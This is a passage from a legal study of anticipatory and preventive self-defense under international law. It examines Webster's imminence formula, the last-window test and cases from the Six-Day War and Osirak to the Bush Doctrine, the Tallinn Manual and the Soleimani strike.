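Evidence of a decision to attack is harder to find. The best evidence is an intercepted order. Without one, analysts look for preparations that are useful for an attack but of little use for defense, such as moving fuel and bridging equipment to the front. A public threat is weaker evidence, especially if it is conditional. A president who promises to destroy his neighbor "if they attack us" has described a counterattack, although he may be lying about his intentions.

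The time left before an attack matters mainly relative to how long the alternatives to force would take. If B's attack is due in six hours and the Security Council cannot do anything useful for two days, the Council is not a real alternative. If the attack is due in six weeks, the Council may be one. Some governments now read imminence more loosely than Webster did. They ask when the last chance to stop an attack will pass, even if the attack itself is further away.

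Other means include warning the attacker, asking an ally of the attacker to intervene, and putting one's own forces on alert. The adviser should ask what the government has tried and why it expects the rest to fail, because an untested assumption that diplomacy is useless will look weak later. A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. If B has definitely decided to attack next year, or could attack tonight but has not decided to, the attack is not imminent under the formula.

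In the earlier example of the dawn attack, A had good answers to the first three questions, but its lawyers would still need to explain why a warning to B would have failed. They should also write down what the government knew before the strike and how reliable its sources were, because a later court may read the planning papers, as the Nuremberg tribunal did.

### The weeks before June 5, 1967

Lawyers' most common example of anticipatory self-defense is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War. Egypt began moving troops into the Sinai peninsula on May 14, 1967, after the Soviet Union wrongly reported that Israel was massing forces against Syria. On May 18, Egypt asked the UN to withdraw the roughly 3,400 peacekeepers who had been stationed between the two armies since the aftermath of the 1956 Suez war. Secretary-General U Thant agreed because the force was on Egyptian territory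 with Egypt's consent.

On May 22 President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that Egypt was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and to strategic goods bound for Israel. The straits were the only sea route to Eilat, Israel's port on the Red Sea. Jordan signed a defense pact with Egypt on May 30. By most estimates, Egypt had roughly 100,000 troops and 900 tanks in the Sinai by early June. On the morning of June 5, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

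Egypt was clearly capable of a grave attack, but it was less clear that such an attack would succeed. On May 26 American officials told Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, that they expected Israel to win even if Egypt struck first. This assessment makes the danger harder to describe as overwhelming, though it does not settle the legal question, since a state need not be about to lose before it may defend itself.

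The evidence that Egypt had decided to attack was mixed. Nasser declared on May 26 that if war came, Egypt's aim would be to destroy Israel. The removal of the peacekeepers and the pact with Jordan were also consistent with a plan to attack. But Nasser had assured U Thant that Egypt would not attack first, and American intelligence thought the Egyptian forces had taken up defensive positions. Historians have since described an Egyptian plan for air strikes in late May, which Nasser canceled. The plan suggests that Israel's fears were reasonable, but its cancellation suggests that Egypt had not decided on war.

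Nobody has produced evidence that Egypt had set a date for an attack after June 5, so it is difficult to say how much time Israel had. Israel had called up most of its reservists, who were also its farmers, drivers and factory workers, and it could not keep them in uniform for long. Its generals also feared that an Egyptian air strike would do terrible damage if Israel waited for it. These were serious reasons to act early, but they do not show that an attack was about to begin.

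Diplomacy was still under way. The United States was trying to assemble a group of naval powers to reopen the straits, and an Egyptian vice president was due in Washington on June 7. Progress was slow, and Israel had grounds to doubt that the naval plan would ever work. Its cabinet had also debated war for two weeks, splitting evenly in late May. Israel was in real danger, but on these facts it did not meet Webster's formula as written. Its case is stronger if "no choice of means" requires only that the alternatives be unlikely to succeed.

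### What Israel claimed and how states reacted

Israel told the Security Council that it was responding to an Egyptian attack, not anticipating one. On June 5 its ambassador, Gideon Rafael, reported that Egyptian armored columns had advanced on Israel and that Egyptian aircraft had taken off toward it, and he invoked Article 51. His report was false, but Eban still told the Council the next day that Egypt had moved first. Eban also spoke at length about the troops and the blockade, and on June 19 he argued before the General Assembly that the blockade was itself an act of war.

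Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin acknowledged in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai had not proved that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. Begin still regarded the 1967 war as self-defense.

If Egypt's blockade of the straits was itself an armed attack, Israel did not act first. Israel had warned in 1957 that it would treat armed interference with its ships in the straits as an attack. Egypt replied that the straits lay in its own waters and that it was still formally at war with Israel, although the Security Council had rejected a similar claim about the Suez Canal in 1951. Even if closing the straits was illegal, it is doubtful that it amounted to an armed attack, since Israel's Mediterranean ports remained open. Israel would also have to show that it needed to destroy Egypt's air force to reopen the shipping route.

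The Security Council demanded a cease-fire without assigning blame. A Soviet proposal to condemn Israel won four of the Council's fifteen votes. In the General Assembly on July 4, a similar condemnation failed by 57 votes to 36, with 23 abstentions. France, which had warned both sides against firing first, publicly condemned Israel for opening hostilities.

Supporters of anticipatory self-defense read these votes as tacit approval. Dinstein saw the Egyptian measures as together forming an attack already taking shape, even if no single measure was enough, and he judged Israel by what it could reasonably believe at the time. John Quigley, an American law professor, argued that Israel's leaders did not expect Egypt to attack. If he is right, Israel fails even a generous version of the test, much as Germany did over Norway. Gray objected that Israel had not claimed a right to anticipate an attack,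 so other states had no such claim to accept or reject.

Gray's objection most weakens the Six-Day War as a precedent. Israel claimed to be responding to an attack, so it was relying on the existing rule, not proposing a new one. The governments that refused to condemn it may have believed this account, blamed Egypt for the crisis, or wanted to keep Israel's withdrawal as a bargaining point. An adviser can fairly cite the war as evidence that many states were unwilling to condemn a first strike after weeks of threats, but not that they had accepted a legal right to make one.

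## Judging a strike against a distant threat: Osirak and the Bush Doctrine

In 1967 Israel faced an army massed near its border. Governments have also used force, or claimed a right to use it, against weapons that nobody was about to fire. Webster's formula would not cover these threats, so any claim of self-defense against them was preventive. An adviser still needs to know these cases because they show what governments argued when they could not point to an imminent attack, and whether other states accepted those arguments.

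### The quarantine of Cuba in 1962

In mid-October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On October 22 President John F. Kennedy announced that the navy would stop ships carrying "offensive" weapons to the island. He called this a "quarantine" because a blockade traditionally implied a state of war, but the United States was still threatening to stop other countries' ships by force.

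Kennedy's advisers had discussed the law three days earlier. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, kept the notes, which Teaching American History has published as *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, thought self-defense could justify military action. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who wanted to bomb the missile sites, agreed. The Justice Department's *Authority Under International Law to Take Action* (1962), written in August before anyone had found missiles, had advised that the United States could use force to end or prevent such a threat, though it should first turn to collective security organizations if time allowed.

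Meeker told the meeting that the situation in Cuba was not an armed attack on any country. He suggested going to the Organization of American States (OAS). Under the Rio Treaty of 1947, two-thirds of its members could recommend force to meet a danger to the peace of the Americas, and Chapter VIII of the UN Charter allows regional bodies like the OAS to deal with such matters. The Security Council was not a workable option because the Soviet Union had a veto.

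*Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962), an unsigned Office of Legal Counsel memorandum of the same day, reached a similar conclusion. It called self-defense "a difficult argument" because Article 51 requires an armed attack, and it called the regional argument "easier". It mentioned writers who would let a state act sooner if waiting would leave it helpless, but did not rely on them. The regional argument would be hard to maintain for an assault on Cuba, whereas the navy could lift a blockade if the OAS refused to support it.

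Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, later gave a more general reason for avoiding Article 51. Just Security's *International Law was Key to Solving the Cold War's Greatest Crisis* recounts that he distinguished placing threatening weapons from threatening to use them. If self-defense covered both, he thought, a government's decision to strike would be "unreviewable" because no objective standard would apply to it.

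The Soviet Union could have used the same argument against American missiles in Turkey. Colman (2019), in *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'*, quotes an American official at the UN who privately admitted that the missiles in Turkey and Cuba were "equally legal". Both countries had consented to hosting them.

The OAS voted for action on October 23. Uruguay's ambassador at first abstained because he had no instructions, but he changed his vote the next day, making the decision unanimous. Cuba had no vote, since the OAS had excluded its government that January. According to the State Department's *Memorandum from Brubeck*, the resolution recommended that members take all measures, including armed force, to stop Cuba from receiving more Soviet military equipment.

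The weak point in this argument was Article 53 of the Charter, which forbids regional "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorization. American lawyers replied that the OAS had only recommended the quarantine, and that enforcement meant measures members were obliged to take. They also argued that the Council had accepted the quarantine by not disapproving of it. This second argument is unconvincing because the United States could have vetoed any disapproval.

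Colman found that American allies supported the quarantine mainly for political reasons. U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, told Fidel Castro that he and his colleagues considered it illegal. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, had dismissed Meeker's insistence on an OAS vote as "all political", but later wrote that the vote had saved the United States from the position of an "outlaw".

Some American scholars defended the quarantine as self-defense, but the US government had considered that claim and decided not to make it, so other states never had to accept or reject it. The case is evidence that American officials in 1962 doubted whether Article 51 covered a new weapon that nobody was about to use.

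### Israel's attack on Osirak

Israel claimed self-defense when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981. Iraq had not yet started the reactor. Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. He said that Israel had to act before the reactor began operating, which would happen within months, because bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

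Israel's case was weak under most parts of Webster's formula. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and probably could not have produced one at Osirak for years. Its leaders were openly hostile, but nobody showed that they had decided on a nuclear attack. Israel also had alternatives to force. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected its facilities. Israel did not trust those inspections, and an inspector who had just resigned told the US Senate that they could miss a weapons program. These doubts were a clearer reason to demand better inspections than to bomb the reactor.

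On June 19 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981), which "strongly condemns" the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The Council cited the IAEA's testimony that inspections in Iraq had been satisfactory, and noted that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress", but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

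The members had different reasons. Britain's ambassador said Israel had faced no "instant or overwhelming necessity", which suggests that a real emergency might have justified a strike. Mexico's delegate rejected self-defense where no armed attack had taken place. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, said her government thought the raid unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. In November the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that called the raid an act of aggression. The resolution passed by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions.

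The Council did not have to choose between the restrictive reading of Article 51, which requires an armed attack, and the wider reading, which also allows self-defense against an imminent one, because Iraq had not attacked and no attack was imminent. Resolution 487 is therefore strong authority against bombing a reactor because of what its owner may do years later, but it does not settle whether a state may stop an attack that is hours away. Two decades later, legal advice from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) cited Osirak for the view that developing or possessing nuclear weapons is not an armed attack. It added that Cold War rivals could have launched their nuclear weapons at short notice, yet possession alone did not justify striking first, even in periods of high tension.

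Opinion of the raid later improved, at least in Washington. After the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid for making that war easier. Historians of the Iraqi program are less sure that the raid helped, and some conclude that it led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. Neither view changes the legal assessment, which depends on what Israel knew in 1981 and what else it could have done.

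### The silence after the strike on Syria

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. In April 2008, American officials said it had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the IAEA judged that it was very likely a reactor. Syria complained to the UN that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it denied having a reactor and soon cleared the site. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until March 2018.

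Any claim that Syria was about to attack would have been hard to support. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons program, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush later wrote that this doubt was why he had refused an Israeli request to bomb the site.

Few governments condemned the raid, and the Security Council took no action. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was one of the few senior officials to criticize Israel openly. He objected that it had bombed the site before inspectors could see it. Supporters of preventive force contrast this response with the Council's unanimous vote to condemn the Osirak strike in 1981, and suggest that states have become more willing to accept attacks on secret nuclear programs.

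They may be right about the politics. Iraq had declared its reactor and admitted inspectors, while Syria had hidden one it was required to declare. Syria also had reasons not to draw attention to the site, and Israel's refusal to comment spared Syria some pressure to retaliate.

Other governments' silence is weak evidence of what the law permits. In 2007 most of them did not know what Israel had bombed, so their silence could not amount to acceptance. By 2018 they knew, but Israel still had not given a legal justification for them to accept. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu instead described the raid as part of a consistent policy of keeping nuclear weapons from Israel's enemies. An unacknowledged strike on a hidden reactor may escape condemnation, but that would not make it lawful.

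### What the Bush administration claimed

A year after Al Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States claimed a broad right to act against distant threats in its published National Security Strategy. This claim became known as the Bush Doctrine. The main passage is in the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*.

The Bush administration began with the traditional rule, noting that lawyers had often accepted a first strike only against an imminent threat, which usually meant "a visible mobilization of armies, navies, and air forces preparing to attack". It then argued that the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to the abilities and aims of its new enemies.

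In the Bush administration's view, terrorists and "rogue states" knew that they would lose a conventional war, so they would use weapons that they could hide, deliver secretly and set off without warning. The administration also doubted that the threat of retaliation would deter them. It argued that terrorists sought martyrdom and had no state to lose, while the leaders of rogue states gambled with their people's lives and saw weapons of mass destruction as "weapons of choice". Some of those states also sponsored terrorists. The administration concluded that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack.

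The strategy set some limits. The United States would not use force against every emerging threat, and other countries should not use "preemption as a pretext for aggression". The administration promised to improve its intelligence, consult closely with allies, and keep any use of force measured and directed at a specific threat.

Part of this argument is sound. Troop movements were only evidence that an attack was near, and a terrorist who smuggles a bomb into a port will not provide that evidence. An adviser can rely on other evidence, such as an intercepted order, without changing the law. Uncertainty about the place also matters little, since a government that knows a bomb will explode tomorrow need not know which city is the target.

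Uncertainty about when an attack will come is more serious. If a government strikes when it cannot tell whether an attack will come this week, in ten years or never, it is acting without proof of imminence rather than proving imminence in a new way. The Arms Control Association had a similar reading of the strategy. In its view, the strategy assumed that hostile actors already had such weapons and meant to use them, and treated this as the "imminent threat".

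In effect, the administration proposed to weigh the probability of an attack and the harm it would do, instead of asking how imminent it was. A small chance of a nuclear attack might then justify force when a large chance of a border raid would not. Ministers have good reason to think about danger this way, but other states cannot easily check the result, because the government that wants to strike makes both estimates. Chayes had made the same objection to a self-defense argument over Cuba.

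Any other government could make its own estimates of a distant threat. In April 2003 India's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, said that India had a better case for acting first against Pakistan than the United States had against Iraq. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state who favored confronting Iraq, had warned in August 2002 that it could not be in America's interest to give every nation a right to act first against threats it defined for itself.

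The White House's description of rogue states does not solve this problem. It listed features such as brutality at home, contempt for international law, support for terrorism and hatred of the United States. Another government could choose different features and classify the United States as a rogue state. The warning about pretexts also did not include a test for recognizing one.

The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* defended the doctrine by citing centuries of international law on imminent threats. It also argued that a credible threat to strike might discourage hostile states from seeking these weapons. But right after defending action against "imminent threats", it quoted the strategy's promise to stop emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The old law offers some support for acting against imminent threats, but not for acting against emerging ones.

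The State Department's legal adviser, William Taft, was more cautious in a November 2002 memorandum. He wrote that the strategy rested on the same legal framework that governments had applied to the *Caroline* and Osirak, and that the United States could still act only if a threat was imminent and action was truly necessary. If he was right, the doctrine didn't change the law as much as its critics feared, but the president also had less freedom to act than the strategy seemed to allow.

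### The legal case for invading Iraq

The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia relied on Security Council resolutions as the legal basis for invading Iraq in March 2003, although many people regard the invasion as the Bush Doctrine in practice. Each government set out this basis in a letter to the Council on March 20. The American letter also described the invasion as necessary to defend the United States and others from the threat posed by Iraq, but did not make self-defense the legal basis.

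Their argument depended on three resolutions. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Resolution 678 authorized force to drive it out and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it a "final opportunity" to comply. The three governments argued that Iraq had wasted this opportunity, and that this ended the ceasefire and revived the 1990 authority to use force.

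In secret advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair on March 7, 2003, Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, accepted that a state may use force against an imminent attack if force is necessary and proportionate. The Guardian later printed the advice as Goldsmith's *Full text* (2005). Goldsmith also thought that the meaning of "imminent" might vary with the circumstances, for example if the danger came from nuclear weapons or from terrorists whom a state was harboring. But there had to be "some degree of imminence". If the American doctrine went further, he wrote, it was "not a doctrine which, in my opinion, exists or is recognised in international law".

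Goldsmith therefore turned to the Council's resolutions. He thought the revival argument was sound in principle, but admitted that it was controversial and that few academic commentators accepted it. Britain thought that only the Council could decide whether Iraq's breach was serious enough, since it had set the terms of the ceasefire, while the United States thought that each state could judge for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other government that shared the American view.

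Goldsmith advised Blair that a further resolution would be the safest course. Britain failed to get one, and by March 17 he had stated publicly that the existing resolutions were enough. The Independent noted that this final opinion relied on reviving Resolution 678, although his earlier advice had warned of difficulties with that argument.

Critics pointed out that the Council had not agreed to automatic military action. When it adopted Resolution 1441, the American ambassador had assured the other members that the text contained no "hidden triggers". Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, called the invasion illegal in 2004. By then American inspectors had searched Iraq and found none of the weapons stockpiles the three governments had expected.

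Whether or not the 2003 invasion of Iraq was lawful, it is a poor precedent for preventive self-defense because the invading governments did not formally rely on that doctrine. The attorney general of Britain, the largest military partner of the United States, had also advised his government that no such right existed.

### The UN's reports of 2004 and 2005

Annan told the General Assembly in September 2003 that claims of a right to strike first could encourage other states to use force unlawfully. He then asked a panel of former ministers, diplomats and other senior figures to study how the UN should deal with new threats. Its report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), replied directly to the Bush Doctrine.

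The panel called the language of Article 51 "restrictive", but said that long-established law lets a threatened state act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The law was less settled than the panel implied.

The panel then considered threats that are not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that a terrorist's nuclear weapon might do too much harm for a state to wait, and that destroying a reactor early might avoid radioactive fallout, as Israel had argued in 1981. But it thought that a government with good arguments and evidence should take them to the Security Council, which can authorize force before a threat becomes imminent.

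The United Nations panel reasoned that if the Council refuses to authorize force, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and to reconsider force later. It considered a unilateral right too dangerous because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It did not favor rewriting or reinterpreting Article 51.

The claim that there will always be time does not fully answer the problem of Osirak. The last chance to destroy a reactor without spreading radiation may be only weeks away when an attack is still years away. The panel could reply that deterrence and containment would still be available after that chance had passed. This is often true of states with nuclear weapons, but it is less reassuring if the weapon might reach a terrorist group.

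The panel also knew that governments distrusted the Council, and admitted that its decisions had often been inconsistent. To improve them, it proposed five tests for authorizing force:

- whether the threat is serious enough
- whether the main purpose is to stop it
- whether force is a last resort
- whether the force is the minimum necessary
- whether acting is likely to do more good than harm

Annan adopted most of this approach in his March 2005 report, *In Larger Freedom*. He wrote that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats, and that the Charter gives the Security Council full authority to use force against "latent" threats, even preventively. He asked the Council to adopt a resolution setting out principles like the panel's five tests.

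World leaders at the UN summit that September did not endorse his reading of Article 51. The Non-Aligned Movement opposed it, and the United States did not want tests that might restrict its freedom to act. The summit's final document called the Charter's provisions "sufficient" to address the full range of threats and reaffirmed the Council's authority, but it did not mention imminent attacks or adopt the five tests.

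With that wording, governments that accept anticipatory self-defense can still say that the Charter already allows it, and those that reject it can say that the leaders declined to recognize it. The result was more clearly negative for preventive self-defense. The United States had argued for a broader right for three years, and the summit did not endorse one.

### What later American strategies kept

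The Bush administration repeated its claim in the National Security Strategy of March 2006, including the point about uncertainty over the time and place of an attack. It also said that the role of "preemption" in American strategy had not changed.

President Barack Obama's 2010 strategy dropped the doctrine. It reserved a right to act alone to defend the country and its interests. But it promised to exhaust other options before war where possible and to seek to follow the standards that govern the use of force. The strategies of 2017 and 2022 did not revive the 2002 argument about adapting the concept of imminence. The 2025 strategy announced a "predisposition to non-interventionism" but praised that year's American strikes on Iran's nuclear program.

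These documents are statements of policy, so their omissions do not establish a change in law. No administration has formally renounced the 2002 claim. But since 2006, American officials defending strikes on terrorists have more often argued for a broader meaning of "imminent" than claimed a right to act without an imminent threat.

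## When the last chance to act comes before the attack is near

The Bush Doctrine was a poor answer to a real problem. A government may have good evidence that an attack is coming but be able to stop it only by acting weeks or months beforehand. A strict reading of Webster's formula would forbid it to act that early. Two barristers, Maleeka Bokhari and Sailesh Mehta, read the formula this way in the Law Gazette in 2026, writing that the threat must be a few hours or a day away.

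The "last window of opportunity" test is meant to solve this problem without accepting preventive war. Under this test, an attack counts as imminent once waiting longer would mean losing the last effective chance to stop it, even if the attack is still some way off.

### What a government would have to show

Brandis (2017) gave the clearest official version of this view as Australia's attorney general, in *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*. He said a state may act when the attacker is "clearly committed to launching an armed attack" and the victim "will lose its last opportunity to effectively defend itself unless it acts".

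An adviser should first consider whether the attacker can carry out the attack. Brandis did not list this as a separate factor, but a government can hardly be committed to an attack it has no means of making.

The next condition is commitment to an attack. Hostility or a contingency plan is not enough, because armies prepare for many wars that their governments never intend to fight.

Finally, the adviser compares what the defender could do now with what it could do later. If a later strike, a missile shield or a change in the attacker's plans would still protect the country, the last chance to act has not yet come.

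Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”* pointed out that whether an attack is about to happen and whether defense is necessary now are different questions, though the answers usually coincide. A state may be able to strike an armed group only while it is assembled across the border, before its members disperse to carry out attacks over a longer period. In the opposite case, an attack is only hours away, but a drone overhead could stop it until minutes before the launch. The last-window test would make the defender wait then, so it is sometimes stricter than a test based on time alone.

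The same article pointed out that Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, had misquoted the *Caroline* letters. He said they described a threatened *attack* as "instant, overwhelming", but Webster had applied those words to the *necessity* of self-defense. This helps supporters of the last window a little, because the need to act can be instant when the attack is not. But they still have to explain how a government with months to spare has "no moment for deliberation".

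### An attack six months away

Suppose that on March 1 state A's spies obtain an order, signed by state B's president, for a missile attack on A's capital on September 1. B has tested the missiles, and they work. They are in an open depot, but on March 8 B will move them into tunnels that none of A's weapons can reach. B can fire them from the tunnels within minutes, and A cannot shoot them down.

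A may not strike under the strict reading, because the attack is six months away, but under the last-window approach A has a serious case for destroying the missiles before March 8.

Even so, the date would make A's legal case harder, because a president who signs an order in March can cancel it in August, as Nasser apparently canceled his air strikes in May 1967. The further off the attack is, the more evidence A needs that B will go through with it. A would also have to use the week it has to try to stop the attack without force, since B might abandon the plan if A confronted it with the order or showed the order to the Security Council.

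Now suppose that the missiles have failed every test, and B's engineers hope to fix them by the summer. B may intend to attack in September, but it can't yet, and nobody knows whether it will be able to by then. If A struck at this point, it would be bombing a weapons program. If B only had to load the fuel, it would be fair to say it was able to attack.

Suppose instead that the missiles work, but the document is a contingency plan that B's president has never approved. The missiles will still go into the tunnels on March 8, and A will lose its best chance to destroy them. But B has not committed to an attack, so A has no right to strike. Israel was in a similar position over Osirak, where it could point to a chance to act that would soon be gone, but not to an Iraqi decision to attack.

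In a last variation, the order is genuine, but B must bring the missiles into the open for a day of fueling before it can fire them. A's aircraft could destroy them then, so March 8 is only the most convenient date for A to act. Under the test, A would have to wait, even though it might lose more pilots that way. Supporters of the test have not settled how risky or unreliable a later chance must be before it no longer counts. Brandis referred to the last "feasible" window, and people can disagree about what is feasible.

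### Bethlehem's principles and the governments that adopted them

The governments that favor a flexible reading of imminence have mostly relied on the work of Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. In 2012 he published sixteen principles on self-defense against armed groups in the *American Journal of International Law*. His eighth principle offers five factors, which he did not regard as exhaustive, for deciding whether an attack is imminent:

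- the nature of the threat and how immediate it is
- how probable an attack is
- whether the attack would continue an existing pattern of armed activity
- how much harm it would probably do if nobody acted
- whether there will be other chances to act effectively while causing less incidental harm

He added that a government need not know where an attack will take place or exactly what form it will take, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking the attack is imminent.

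The State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, endorsed this approach in April 2016. That December, the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016) repeated the five factors almost word for word. Bethlehem had written about armed groups, but the Obama administration applied his factors to any first use of force "against another State or on its territory".

The Trump administration appears to have kept this standard. It told Congress in an update, also titled *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, that any topic not covered in the update or its classified annex remained unchanged. Its 2019 report of the same title again built on the 2016 text.

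Britain followed in January 2017. In *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, Wright called these the right factors for judging attacks by armed groups, a narrower use than the American one. He said the government also asks, "Could this be our last clear opportunity to take action?" But he did not say whether a last opportunity would be enough if the attack was still distant. He also rejected the use of force to "prevent a threat from materialising in the first place".

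Bethlehem's wording excused uncertainty about the place and nature of an attack. Wright went further and thought a state need not know the "specific target and timing" either, which is closer to the Bush administration's claim that it could act despite uncertainty about time and place.

Uncertainty about timing is easier to accept if the attacker is clearly committed. In an example from Brandis, terrorists have hidden bombs in a country and can set them off from abroad. They usually stop using their phones at some point before an attack, and they have just done so. Nobody knows when the attack will come, but the planted bombs show that the terrorists are committed. Uncertainty about timing is harder to accept when a government knows only that a hostile group might attack someday.

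In his April 2017 lecture, Brandis adopted Bethlehem's factors without limiting them to armed groups, and added the last-window test. He also rejected what he called "pre-emptive" self-defense against threats that "have not yet crystallised".

Brandis's test requires the attacker to have committed to the attack, however terrible it would be. None of the five factors requires such a decision, although probability comes close. A government that only weighed the factors could therefore let the scale of a possible attack make up for its low probability, much as the Bush administration proposed. An adviser can use the factors to organize the evidence, but should not call an attack imminent without evidence of commitment.

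The American, British and Australian statements do not show that customary law has changed. The three governments are close allies that had discussed the subject together, and Wright acknowledged that other states would disagree, some because they feared that aggressive neighbors would abuse the doctrine. Brandis called his approach unsettled but not controversial. For support he cited two texts by groups of experts, but these texts are not state practice.

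In *Most significant shift in a generation*, Rights Watch (UK) objected that Wright had weakened the limits on force. The group argued that imminence requires a specific, identifiable attack in the foreseeable future. The foreseeable future can extend beyond a few hours, so the group's main disagreement with Wright was probably about how much a government must know about the attack.

### The Tallinn rule for cyber attacks

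The expert texts that Brandis cited include the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the 2017 edition of a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under its Rule 73, the right of self-defense arises if a cyber armed attack "occurs or is imminent". Most of the experts who wrote it explained imminence in terms of the last window of opportunity to act, and Brandis's test closely follows their wording. They accepted that this window could come long before the attack.

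This approach appeals to cyber lawyers because an attacker can launch a destructive operation in a split second. A state that had to wait until the launch was near might have no time to respond.

The manual's experts considered a "logic bomb", malicious code that stays dormant until certain conditions occur. They thought inserting one was an imminent armed attack if those conditions were likely to occur and the damage would be grave enough. They compared this to laying mines in a shipping lane.

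They took a different view of malware that the intruder must trigger remotely. If the intruder has only gained the ability to attack later, no attack is imminent. If it has decided to attack, the attack becomes imminent when the victim must act or lose its chance to defend itself. Brandis also raised the logic bomb in his lecture, but thought it unwise to answer such questions in the abstract.

It is hard to know when the last chance to stop a cyber attack will pass. Hayward (2017), in *Evaluating the “Imminence” of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense*, noted that lawyers had paid little attention to how the technology affects this judgment. An intruder may have a second way into the network that the defender has not found, or may have only one, which the defender may be able to close. O’Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in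 the Cyber Context*, argued that force is unnecessary if firewalls or similar defenses would reliably stop the attack, and that repairing the vulnerability may be enough. If engineers can install a patch tonight, the government has not reached its last chance to stop the attack.

The 2017 edition of the *Tallinn Manual* is still the latest. NATO CCDCOE, the research center in Estonia that led the project, says on its *Tallinn Manual* page that the text represents only the views of its nineteen authors. In 2021 the center invited experts to contribute to a third edition that would take account of newer state practice. In August 2026 Just Security's profile of Marko Milanovic, one of the general editors, still described that edition as ongoing.

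### The killing of Qassem Soleimani

On January 3, 2020, an American drone strike near Baghdad airport killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad. The strike also killed Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, a senior Iraqi militia leader. A week earlier, a rocket attack in Iraq had killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed its bases. The militia's supporters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad.

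President Donald Trump said Soleimani had been plotting "imminent and sinister attacks" on American diplomats and soldiers. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also called the attacks imminent, but admitted that officials did not know precisely when or where they would happen. Trump then said he believed Soleimani had planned to attack four embassies. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he had not seen specific evidence of this.

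Attorney General William Barr called imminence "something of a red herring". He argued that in a campaign of repeated attacks, the United States did not need to know the exact time and place of the next one. His argument resembles Bethlehem's factor about patterns of armed activity. Trump wrote on Twitter that imminence did not really matter because of Soleimani's "horrible past".

In its Article 51 letter of January 8, the United States instead justified the strike as a response to an "escalating series of armed attacks in recent months" by Iran and the militias it supported. It said the strike was meant to deter Iran from further attacks and weaken its ability to carry them out. The letter did not claim that an attack was imminent. In February the White House told Congress that the earlier attacks were sufficient justification.

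The administration relied on past attacks, so it did not have to prove a secret plot. But self-defense does not allow a state to punish attacks that are over, so the administration still had to show that Iran's attacks were continuing and that killing Soleimani was necessary to stop them. It also had to show that Iran's link to the militias' attacks went beyond supplying arms, since under the Nicaragua judgment arming a group is not itself an armed attack.

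Under the 2016 policy, a state that has lawfully begun to defend itself against an enemy need not show that another attack is imminent before each later strike, as long as hostilities continue. The United States might have relied on this rule instead of showing that an attack was imminent, but it would first have had to show that it was already in such a conflict with Iran, not only with a militia in Iraq.

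The public claims do not satisfy the last-window test either. Iran and its allies were clearly able to attack Americans, but officials published no evidence that either had committed to a particular attack, and did not show that the strike was the last chance to prevent one. Soleimani's arrival in Baghdad was a rare opportunity to kill him, but that does not make it the last chance to prevent an attack. If his plans were well advanced, his subordinates might have carried them out anyway, and the United States could have evacuated or reinforced its embassies.

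Agnès Callamard, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, concluded that July that the strike was unlawful on the evidence the United States had provided. Secret intelligence might have supported the claim of imminence, but other governments could not assess intelligence they had not seen, and the American letter did not make a last-window argument. The killing is therefore weak support for the doctrine.

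### Whether "last chance" means the defender's convenience

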